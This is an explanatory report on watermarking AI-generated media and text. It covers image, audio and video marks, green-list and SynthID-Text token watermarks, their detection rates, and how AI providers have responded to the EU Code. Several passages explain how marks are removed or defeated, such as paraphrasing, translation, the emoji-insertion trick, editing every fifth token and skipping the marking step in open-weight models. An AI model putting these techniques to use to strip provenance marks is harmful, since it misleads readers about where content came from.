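- *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) makes the watermark resemble speech, so that it can be stronger without becoming more noticeable.
- *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) inserts the message into a codec-like network's internal representation of the sound, whereas AudioSeal adds its pattern to the sound wave.
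- *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) presents Redwing, which influences a speech model's choice of audio codes during generation. Its developers fitted it to one codec and suggest that using several might make it more robust.

Audio watermarks may survive alterations better when they are added during generation. *MusicMark* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.869 after various alterations for its own method, against 0.400 for a version of AudioSeal. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) also reports that marking during generation is more robust for speech. Both papers compare their own new method with a rival's, so independent tests might show a smaller gap.

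### Pixel Seal for video

Pixel Seal is Meta's successor to Video Seal and watermarks images and video. It shrinks each frame to 256 × 256 pixels, computes a pattern that encodes a 256-bit message and enlarges the pattern to the frame's original size. It then weakens the pattern in smooth areas such as sky, where viewers would notice it most.

Computing a new pattern for every frame is slow, and marking only every fourth frame can cause flicker. Neighbouring frames usually show much the same scene, so Pixel Seal averages part of the encoder's work across them (four at a time in the main tests) and adapts only the finer details to each frame. In one configuration this made marking 2.2 times as fast. The detector can combine evidence from all the frames before giving a result.

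Compression damages watermarks more in video than in still images. Souček and colleagues tested the first three seconds of 121 AI-generated clips. The decoder correctly read practically every bit in unaltered clips, 97% after geometric changes such as cropping, and 86% after compression. Cropping, a change in brightness and compression together reduced this to 70%, or about 179 of 256 bits. This average is above the threshold of 167, but some clips may have fallen below it. Souček and colleagues don't report the share of clips a detector would find at a fixed false-positive rate.

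Kazempourradi and colleagues did apply such a threshold, but to only six clips. All six passed at Pixel Seal's default strength after compression with H.264, a common video format. A stronger watermark does not always perform better. After every alteration tested, Video Seal performed worse at its highest setting than at a moderate one, partly because compression also damaged the stronger pattern.

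The computing needed for watermarking costs little. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate about $0.97 for an hour of high-definition video with Pixel Seal and $4.90 for 1,000 hours of audio with AudioSeal. Their estimates leave out storage, detection and idle machines. Even so, a commercial provider would find it hard to argue under Article 50(2) that adding a watermark costs too much.

### What survives ordinary use?

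The SynthID-O result in the table comes from Gowal and colleagues, and the others come from Kazempourradi and colleagues. The tests used different edits and different definitions of success, so the results cannot be used to rank the watermarks.

| Watermark | Material | Alteration | Success | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 10,000 photographs | 30 edits of random strength | 99.98% detected | 0.1%, set in advance |
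| Pixel Seal | 85 images | JPEG compression | All detected | About 6 in 10 million, calculated |
| TrustMark-Q | Product photographs | 35 edits | Full message read in 62% | 2.7% of edited, unmarked copies |
| AudioSeal | 46 clips | MP3 compression | Full message read in 97.8% | None in 46 clips |
| AudioSeal | 200 recordings | 20 edits | Full message read in 24% | 1 in 8,400 edited, unmarked copies |
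| Video Seal | 120 clips | 24 edits | 92% matched the expected message | None observed |

AudioSeal's 24% is lower than its detection rate would be, because the test counted even one wrong bit as a failure. But no watermark survived changes in pitch, tempo or speed, and people often make such changes to music.

Some image watermarks survive cropping much better than others. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped images to 70% of each side, or about half the picture, TrustMark's decoder got roughly 60% of the bits right, below the 74% it needed. Pixel Seal got 83% right with only a quarter of the picture left, above its lower threshold of 65%. Gowal and colleagues also found TrustMark weak against rotations, crops and similar edits, after which about 41% of marked photographs were detected.

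Whether a watermark survives a screenshot depends on what else is on the screen. TrustMark failed in Kazempourradi and colleagues' simulation of a picture inside a larger screenshot, but performed much better in a simulated photograph of a picture, with tilt, blur and camera noise. If the screenshot of the flooded station also shows the app's buttons and text, the picture editor should probably crop them out before using a detector.

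Video Seal failed to detect its watermark in some simulated screen recordings and when the marked clip played in a small window over another video. All these tests simulated screens, cameras and loudspeakers in software. Under the Code, marks should survive filming a screen and re-recording sound, but the evidence that they do is much more limited than the evidence on compression.

Averages may also hide differences between kinds of content. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven major watermark benchmarks and found that only AudioMarkBench, which covered 25 languages, reported results by language or population group. Under some alterations, detectors wrongly reported watermarks in women's speech more often than in men's, and Georgian and Esperanto had unusual rates of missed watermarks. A provider that tests only English speech could easily overlook such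 problems, even if its system is sold throughout the EU.

All these figures concern ordinary use, but someone trying to remove a watermark can often make it undetectable without obviously damaging the content.

### Open-weight software

When a provider runs an image generator on its own servers, users receive only the marked picture. With open-weight software, users run the whole process themselves. If the program adds the watermark in a separate step after generation, they can skip that step and get unmarked pictures without affecting the model. Gowal and colleagues list being easy to turn on or off as one advantage of a separate step, but with open-weight software, users can also turn the watermark off.

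Leaving the watermark on may not help much either. Gowal and colleagues report that Stability AI used invisible-watermark, an open software library, for its image models. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two of the library's methods. After ordinary JPEG compression, the simpler method recovered 51.8% of the bits correctly, barely better than guessing, while the other recovered 97.4%.

Developers can instead train the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model produces marked pictures without a separate step that could be skipped. Stable Signature did this for the part of the model that produces the pixels. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) presents DistSeal, which also builds the watermark into the model and is meant to suit open-source releases. For audio, *LambdaMark* (2026) describes "radioactive" watermarks, which a model inherits from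 marked training data. In an earlier project, researchers trained a music generator on marked recordings so that it would inherit the watermark.

When the watermark is in the weights, disabling it requires altering the model rather than changing a setting. Most casual users won't do that, but someone with the skill and computing power can, because they have the complete model. Further training for an innocent purpose, such as teaching the model a new drawing style, may also weaken the watermark.

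If a developer builds a watermark into an open model, apps that other companies build on it would also produce watermarked images. Every copy of the model would normally embed the same message, which shows that AI made the image but not who ran the software. Showing that AI made the image is enough for Article 50(2). But the Code only encourages developers to build marks into their models, and developers cannot add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

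## How is text watermarked, and how well can the mark be detected?

Text has no pixels or sound samples that software could adjust slightly, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words. Developers can mark finished text by swapping in synonyms or adding special Unicode characters. Dathathri, See and colleagues warn in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that this can leave noticeable traces. Google and Anthropic instead apply their watermarks while the language model is picking each token.

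### How a model picks the next token

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $l_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_i e^{l_i}}$$

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

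Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" are both likely next words, and it hardly matters to the reader which one the random draw picks. A watermark uses choices like this one. There is no choice to use after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", because the only right continuation is "Mathematica". In technical terms, entropy is high after the first phrase and close to zero after the second.

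The three methods below all use a secret key to influence the draw of each token. Before each draw, software computes a hash of the key and the last few tokens. The hash is used as a seed, a starting number for generating values that look random but can be reproduced by anyone with the key. A detector with the key recomputes these values from the text and checks whether the words fit them more often than chance would explain. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model, so checking takes little compute.

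### The green-list method

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use the seed to divide the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. The lists change with the preceding text, so a word may be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next.

In the simplest version, the model can pick only green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists picks a green token about half the time, so a dozen in a row would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. But this version damages text where only one word fits. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model has to write something else.

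The practical version merely favours green tokens by adding a constant δ to their logits before the softmax. Setting δ = 2 multiplies each green token's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The effect depends on how much choice the model has, as these calculated examples with one green and one red candidate show.

| Model's own probabilities | Green token's probability after the boost |
|---|---|
| Green 50%, red 50% | 88% |
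| Green 10%, red 90% | 45% |
| Green 1%, red 99% | 7% |

When one word is nearly certain, the model usually still writes it. Quality can suffer in the case shown in the middle row, where a word that the model would have used one time in ten now appears almost half the time, in place of a much more likely word.

### Counting green tokens

To check a text of $T$ tokens, the detector counts the green ones, $G$. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text should have about γT green tokens. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

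$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60% of a text's tokens are green. A 200-token text would have 120 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z = 20/√50, or about 2.8. An 800-token text would have 480, compared with 400 expected by chance, so z = 80/√200, or about 5.7. An unmarked text would reach the first value about once in 430 cases and the second about once in 130 million. For the same share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so the longer text is much stronger evidence of a watermark.

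Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked when z exceeds 4, which gives a calculated false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Reaching that threshold takes about 1,600 tokens if 55% of them are green, 400 if 60% are, and 45 if 80% are. The share of green tokens depends largely on the text's entropy, so a watermark may be detectable in far fewer tokens in a short story than in a list of facts.

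The link between entropy and detection can be made exact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues define "spike entropy", which is low when the probability is concentrated on one or a few tokens:

$$S(p,c)=\sum_k \frac{p_k}{1+c\,p_k}$$

The constant $c$ depends on δ and γ. For δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, it is about 0.76, and the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy, S. This minimum is 50%, the same as in unmarked text, when the model is always certain of the next token (S = 0.57), and rises to 88% when the model has a very wide choice at every step (S close to 1).

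In their experiment, OPT-1.3B, an older and fairly small model, continued about 500 news-style texts by roughly 200 tokens each. The average spike entropy was 0.807. At that level, the expected number of green tokens in 200 is guaranteed to be at least 142, and the actual average was 159.5. The detector found 98.4% of the marked texts with δ = 2, but only 76.7% with δ = 1. It tended to miss texts in which the model had repeated a memorised passage from its training data or filled in a rigid format, such as a list of times and dates.

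The calculated false-positive rate assumes that each token in an unmarked text is green or red independently of the others. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unmarked article that repeats the name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

### Aaronson's keyed randomness

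The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different kind of watermark in 2022, while working at OpenAI. It replaces only the random numbers used to draw each token and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Aaronson explains the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally likely, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The software uses the key to give each candidate token a value that looks random, then picks the token with the highest value.

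When the probabilities differ, the rule has to take them into account. Each candidate $i$ gets a keyed value $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 70% and a keyed value of 0.6, while "overcast" has a probability of 30% and a keyed value of 0.9. The results are 0.6^(1/0.7) = 0.48 for "grey" and 0.9^(1/0.3) = 0.70 for "overcast", so the model writes "overcast". In another context the keyed values are different, and the model may write "grey" instead.

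Averaged over the keyed values, each token wins exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that one candidate's result is below some number $x$ is $x^{p_i}$. The chance that token $i$ has the largest result is therefore

$$\int_0^1 p_i x^{p_i-1}\prod_{j\neq i}x^{p_j}\,dx=\int_0^1 p_i\,dx=p_i$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 and the powers of $x$ cancel. "Grey" still wins 70% of the time.

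The detector looks up the keyed value of each token in a text. In unmarked text, these values average 0.5. In marked text, the chosen token's value averages 0.67 if the model had two equally likely options and 0.91 if it had ten. With only one option, the average is 0.5 again, so this method depends on entropy as much as the green list does.

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. One drawback is that the same prompt can produce the same answer every time, because the keyed draw is no longer truly random. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary randomness, which varies the answers more but weakens the watermark.

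The literature classifies this method inconsistently. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* groups it with the green list, among methods that alter the next-token probabilities, but also reports that it is distortion-free. Nemecek and colleagues place it among methods that replace only the randomness. The calculation above supports their classification.

### A tournament between tokens

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, also replaces the source of randomness, but it chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

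The software first draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. It then uses the key and the last four tokens to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament between the candidates. In each match, the token with the higher score advances, and the software breaks ties at random.

Take a tournament of two rounds for the weather sentence. The software draws four candidates: "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "windy". The key gives these scores:

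| Token | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey" by 1 to 0, and "windy" beats the other. In the final, "overcast" beats "windy" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "overcast" even though "grey" had the most entries.

A detector with the key can later recompute that "overcast" scored 1 in both rounds at this position. It averages such scores over all $T$ tokens and all $m$ rounds:

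$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$, given the seed $r_t$. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text should average higher. Unlike image watermarks, the published version carries no message, so the detector measures only how well the text fits the key.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Actually running them all would require about a billion candidates for every token, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing every candidate. More rounds give the detector more evidence, although each uses up some of the available entropy and later rounds add less.

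With two competitors per match, the tournament does not change a token's chances on average. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%, and there is a single round. The software draws "grey" twice in 49% of cases and one of each in 42%. Over many keys, each token wins half of the mixed matches, so "grey" wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. With three competitors, it would win only about 68% of the time. Larger matches distort the probabilities but leave a stronger signal. Dathathri and colleagues offer both a configuration that distorts the probabilities and one that does not distort them, and Google uses the second.

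Entropy limits the signal in the same example, because the key can influence the choice only in mixed matches. The winners of those matches have an average score of 0.75, since a winner scores 0 only if both tokens do. With 42% mixed matches, the expected score for the round is 0.605. If "grey" had a probability of 99%, only about 2% of matches would be mixed and the expected score would be 0.505, almost the same as in unmarked text.

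The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the key decides | Effect on the model's probabilities | What the detector measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Which tokens get a boost | Shifts them towards green tokens | Number of green tokens |
| Aaronson's method | The random values used for the draw | None on average | Keyed values of the chosen tokens |
| SynthID-Text, two competitors per match | Which candidates win their matches | None on average | Mean score over all rounds |
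| SynthID-Text, more than two | Which candidates win their matches | Shifts them | Mean score over all rounds |

"None on average" still allows some effects on the text. If the same four tokens occur twice in a response, they produce the same seed, and the repeated bias can make the model loop. SynthID-Text therefore turns the watermark off when a context recurs within a response. Different responses to the same prompt can still become more alike, because they share a key.

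The tournament adds little computing time. In a test with Google's open model Gemma 7B, it increased the time per token by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Watermarking is more complicated in large services, which often use a small model to draft several tokens that the large model then accepts or rejects. For such text, Dathathri and colleagues designed one method that preserves the signal but may slow the system down, and another that preserves the speed but may weaken the signal.

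All three methods operate outside the trained network, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, as with image generators. Researchers have tried to build text watermarks into the weights instead. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* describes two such approaches. In one, a model learns the watermark pattern from the output of a watermarked model. The other adds small random changes to the weights, and these changes serve as the key. The paper recommends more research on such methods, but Google and Anthropic report using other ones.

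### Does a watermark make the text worse?

Google tested SynthID-Text with users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

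This is strong evidence that users did not notice a general decline in quality, but weaker evidence about small effects on particular tasks, because each user saw only one version and Google published only overall figures. Google also ran the test itself, on the configuration designed to leave quality unchanged. In a smaller study, Dathathri and colleagues had people compare marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The researchers published the data, so others can check it.

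Nemecek and colleagues ran an independent test in 2026. They could not switch off the watermark in a commercial chatbot, so they applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used the configuration that does not distort the probabilities.

Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. The first answer was watermarked. The second was unmarked but used the same sampling seed, the number that starts the ordinary random draws, so comparing the two showed the watermark's effect. The third was also unmarked but used a different seed, and it served as a control because two ordinary answers to the same question also differ. Before the test, Nemecek and colleagues set the largest difference they would still count as equivalence.

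For prose, every result was within those limits, and the watermark had no measurable effect beyond that of an ordinary change of seed. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, fell by 0.3% on both models, against a limit of 5% in either direction. Changing only the seed moved it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge that was not told which answers were marked rated most pairs of marked and unmarked answers as ties. The marked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama.

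The results for code were less uniform. The models wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, and the researchers ran these solutions against reference tests.

| Model | Passed with watermark | Passed without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.8% | 61.4% | +0.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 63.8% | −3.1 points |

The gain on Gemma is too small to distinguish from chance. The loss on Llama is statistically significant, and its confidence interval extends slightly beyond the five-point limit. This loss is surprising because the method leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. That average is over all possible keys, though, and the particular keys used in a test may happen to result in slightly worse code. Tests with many different keys could show whether this explains the loss.

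Earlier research had found clearer harm from a watermark that shifts token probabilities. According to Nemecek and colleagues, applying it to every token of a program made the code less likely to work, and restricting it to high-entropy tokens largely solved the problem. This finding does not directly apply to SynthID-Text as Google configures it.

### How much marked text does a detector find?

The detection results from the same experiment were much less favourable. Nemecek and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. The detector then found 39% of the marked prose from each model at 200 tokens, and between 56% and 59% at 400 tokens.

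Detection improved with length, but more slowly than expected from the square-root rule. If every response carried the same signal per token, a detection rate of 39% at 200 tokens should rise to roughly 72% at 400. The improvement was probably smaller because responses differ in entropy, and doubling the length of a response helps very little unless it contains many free choices.

These rates are also far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported at about the same length.

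| Watermark and model | Length | False-positive rate | Marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, OPT-1.3B | About 200 tokens | 0.003%, calculated | 98.4% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |

The green list did better even though its threshold was much stricter. This is partly because it shifted the probabilities, which the SynthID-Text configuration avoids. The results also depend on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. OPT-1.3B is small and predates ChatGPT, so its results are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a modern chatbot's answers.

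In direct comparisons on the same models, Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method in text of the same length, especially when entropy was low. Its distorting configuration gave a better trade-off between detection and quality than the green list. So the low rates in the later test are not a reason for a provider to choose one of the older methods instead.

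Watermarks in code were barely detectable. Nemecek and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For full-length prose, the chance was 78% on Gemma and 82% on Llama, but for code it was only 55% and 57%. Between 25% and 31% of the marked programs were identical to their unmarked counterparts, so no detector could tell them apart. Many programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. The European Commission's exclusion of source code means providers do not have to explain these results, but an authority that rejected the exclusion would face a mark that hardly works.

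The experiment may understate how well detection works in commercial products. It covered two fairly small open-weight models, English prompts and one configuration. The detector simply averaged the scores, although the open-source release also includes a trained detector. Dathathri and colleagues found that other scoring methods can improve detection. Google and Anthropic may use different settings. For example, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's Claude models leave text unmarked below some level of entropy, or what that level is.

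Even with these reservations, the 39% detection rate is hard to reconcile with the "basic level of reliability" on which Bontcheva and colleagues based the Code's 200-token threshold. The detector missed about six in ten marked texts at that length, and would have missed more under a stricter limit on false positives. The Code does not define "basic", so a signatory with such results would not clearly be in breach, but few people would call a detector reliable if it missed most marked texts.

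A provider could improve on this by using a better detector, or by switching to the distorting configuration and accepting some loss of quality. It could also use a detector that returns "uncertain" when the evidence is too weak for "watermarked" or "unwatermarked", as Google's released detector can. This reduces errors among the remaining results, but short texts may often be labelled "uncertain".

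### What editing does to the signal

A watermark in a long text usually remains detectable after a few changes. Each token's score depends only on that token and the few before it, so an edit at the start of an essay does not affect the scores at the end. For the same reason, reordering whole paragraphs does little harm to the watermark.

An edit destroys more of the watermark when more preceding tokens go into the seed. SynthID-Text uses four, so replacing one token disturbs its own score and those of the next four. If somebody replaces every twentieth token, a quarter of the scores become random, and the text has to be about 1.8 times as long to give the same confidence. If they replace every fifth token, no sequence of five stays intact and the signal is gone. Aaronson recommended considering this effect when choosing the sequence length. Shorter sequences survive heavier editing, but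 longer ones make the watermark harder to notice.

A green-list watermark survives more editing when more of the text's tokens are green to begin with. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens, at least 600 green ones remain and z is still 6.3. They estimate that removing the watermark from a long text generally requires changing about a quarter of the tokens. But a 1,000-token text with only 60% green tokens has a z of 6.3 before any edits. If somebody who doesn't know the lists then changes 200 scattered tokens, z falls to about 3.8, just below the threshold.

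Mixing marked and human text also makes the mark harder to detect. If a student inserts 200 marked tokens, 60% of them green, into an essay with 600 tokens of their own, the marked passage alone has a z of 2.8, but the whole essay has a z of only 1.4. A detector that examines passages separately can do better, and Aaronson thought it possible in principle to identify which parts of a long text came from the model. Human text that a model has corrected may contain too few of the model's words for the mark to be detected. Nemecek and colleagues note that few error rates have been published for mixed text, although much everyday writing with AI is mixed.

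Some simple tricks disrupt the seeds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe one in which the user asks the chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The model's seeds depended on the emojis, so the detector computes the wrong seeds from the cleaned text. Replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet also changes the tokens, but a detector can convert the characters back before checking the text.

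Paraphrasing is a more serious problem because it replaces most of the word sequences while keeping the meaning. Aaronson said his method would not detect text that another AI had paraphrased, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark. Partial rewriting may leave a watermark detectable, since a few unchanged sentences in a long essay can be enough.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in 2023 that paraphrasing makes the text worse because the attacker has to use a weaker model, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one. This argument is less reassuring when good models are freely available, because rewording a text is easier than working out what it should say. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark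 that preserves quality. The result depends on those assumptions, but it suggests that better engineering alone will not make text watermarks permanent.

Translation removes the watermark because it replaces the tokens. Aaronson's example is a student who asks for an essay in French and puts it through Google Translate. A watermark that survived this would have to be in the ideas or the style, and Aaronson doubted that anyone would want a model tied to one way of writing. Translating with Claude also adds Anthropic's watermark, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude generates every word of the translation.

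Under the Code, marks should survive paraphrasing and round-trip translation. Current text watermarks do not meet that standard for chat replies, which have no metadata as a backup. Signatories therefore have to rely on the Code's qualification that robustness is required only "to the extent technically feasible".

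## How have AI providers responded?

Most of the large Western AI companies have signed the Code, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adopted text watermarks despite the technique's weaknesses. Google has watermarked text since 2024 with little public reaction. OpenAI is limiting its watermark mainly to users in the EU. Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models everywhere, which led to a public dispute in August 2026.

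### Who signed the provider section

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, but that total includes signatories of both its sections. On 18 November, the European Commission counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the provider section and the other 163 had only made commitments about labels. Nemecek and colleagues therefore overstate the number of signatories that have committed to providing detection systems, which they put at roughly 190.

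Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the provider section. So have the language model developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia. The list of signatories does not include xAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple, Adobe or any of the main Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The list of signatories is a poor guide to who marks content. Adobe started one of the projects behind C2PA, and Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that Google's detector would soon cover Apple's models. Meanwhile, the signatories to the provider section include the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, which presumably generate far less content than Midjourney's users.

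Companies that have not signed must still mark AI-generated content. The European Commission warns that different market surveillance authorities will assess their measures individually. This probably matters less for xAI, whose Grok chatbot runs on the company's own model and so should fall under the AI Office.

### What the largest providers mark

The table is current as of early December 2026. Its entries for Anthropic come from the company itself, and those for OpenAI's images come from OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). Google's come from Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). For Meta, the information on C2PA metadata comes from a comparison by InfoQ (2026), and the information on the watermark comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025).

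| Provider | Content | Mark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text | Watermark based on SynthID-Text | Worldwide |
| Anthropic | Supported files, such as PNG and JPEG | C2PA metadata | Where Claude can create files |
| Google | Text | SynthID-Text | Gemini |
| Google | Images, audio and video | SynthID | Google's generators |
| OpenAI | Text | textGrain, its own watermark | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; API customers worldwide who opt in |
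| OpenAI | Images | C2PA metadata and SynthID | ChatGPT, Codex and the API |
| Meta | Images | C2PA metadata and a watermark | Meta's image generation |

OpenAI also offers a public tool for identifying audio from its models. Meta's researchers have published watermarks for sound and video, such as AudioSeal and Pixel Seal, but this does not show that Meta's products use them. The signatures of Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs commit them to marking content but do not show which of their products already do so.

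Google's SynthID now also marks other companies' output, including OpenAI's images and Claude's text. By October, Google's detector covered four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Sharing a technique makes interoperability easier, but an attack that works on SynthID may then work on several companies' marks.

Anthropic's image files appear to fall short of the Code's two-layer rule. The company describes signed metadata but no watermark in the pixels, so a screenshot would carry neither mark. Anthropic could argue that charts and diagrams have too little texture to hide a watermark, though that argument would be weaker for detailed illustrations.

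In August 2026, Google let users remove the visible watermark from AI content but kept the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). This is consistent with Article 50(2). But people who see content without the visible watermark now need a detector to learn that AI made it, unless the person who published it labelled it.

### California and China

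Rules in California and China also push many of the same companies towards marking. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the marking duty. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it covers AI-generated images, video and audio from systems publicly accessible in California with more than a million monthly users. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000. The law does not cover text, so it cannot explain the new text watermarks. China had already taken steps to ban unmarked AI images when the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* appeared in 2023. Its later labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require hidden labels in the metadata of generated files and, in many cases, visible labels too. Chinese developers that have not signed the Code should therefore already be marking files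 in China, although metadata alone would not meet the Code's standard for images. A company that sells an image generator in all three markets has good reason to build in marking once and leave it on everywhere.

### Why OpenAI waited until 2026

Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024. Shortly before the Code was finished, the newsletter writer mvidmar still described Google as the only company with a text watermark in production.

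In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year. The company was divided over releasing them. Doing so seemed responsible, but some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked their text.

OpenAI also gave public reasons for holding back, listed by Nemecek and colleagues. It said that the watermark was too easy to remove, that even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag many texts at ChatGPT's scale, and that detection would most burden people who rely heavily on AI help with writing, such as non-native speakers. These are serious concerns, but holding back also served the company's commercial interest, so it is hard to know how much the concerns influenced the decision.

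Under the AI Act, providers could no longer put off marking AI-generated content. In August 2026, OpenAI's efforts still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. On 5 October, the company announced a text watermark called textGrain in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, while warning that the technology was early and had "significant limitations". API customers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models, could opt in immediately. OpenAI planned to add the watermark to text from ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex in the EU within weeks.

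Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages in tests with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

The first figure is about twice the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at the same length and false-positive rate. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" SynthID and other approaches, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The comparison is uncertain because the two tests used different models and OpenAI tested its own product. Under the Code, marks should survive synonym replacement as far as this is technically feasible, so the second figure is a problem for OpenAI.

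Limiting the watermark to EU users is also legally risky, because the marking duty can cover text that a customer elsewhere generates for readers in the EU. OpenAI surely knows that businesses outside the EU write for European readers, even if it could argue that it cannot foresee where a particular text will end up.

The API option helps companies that build apps on OpenAI's models, since they cannot add this kind of watermark themselves. But they have to switch it on, and a developer that overlooks the setting could be in breach even though OpenAI offers a suitable mark.

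### Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its help pages that every Claude model launched on or after 2 August would watermark its text. According to Barnes & Thornburg, users cannot turn the watermark off. It applies in all of Anthropic's own products and when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

On 14 August, Anthropic explained that it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI's later launch suggests that a provider can limit a watermark to users in one region. Anthropic's approach is still legally safer, because people can copy text across borders.

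Anthropic also said in August that it would add watermarks to its older models over the following months. By early December, it listed 19 models with text watermarks, including the much older Claude Opus 3. For six of them (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from its default.

These settings control the random draw of each token. The software divides the logits by the temperature before calculating the probabilities, so a lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier. Top-k restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens. Top-p restricts it to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

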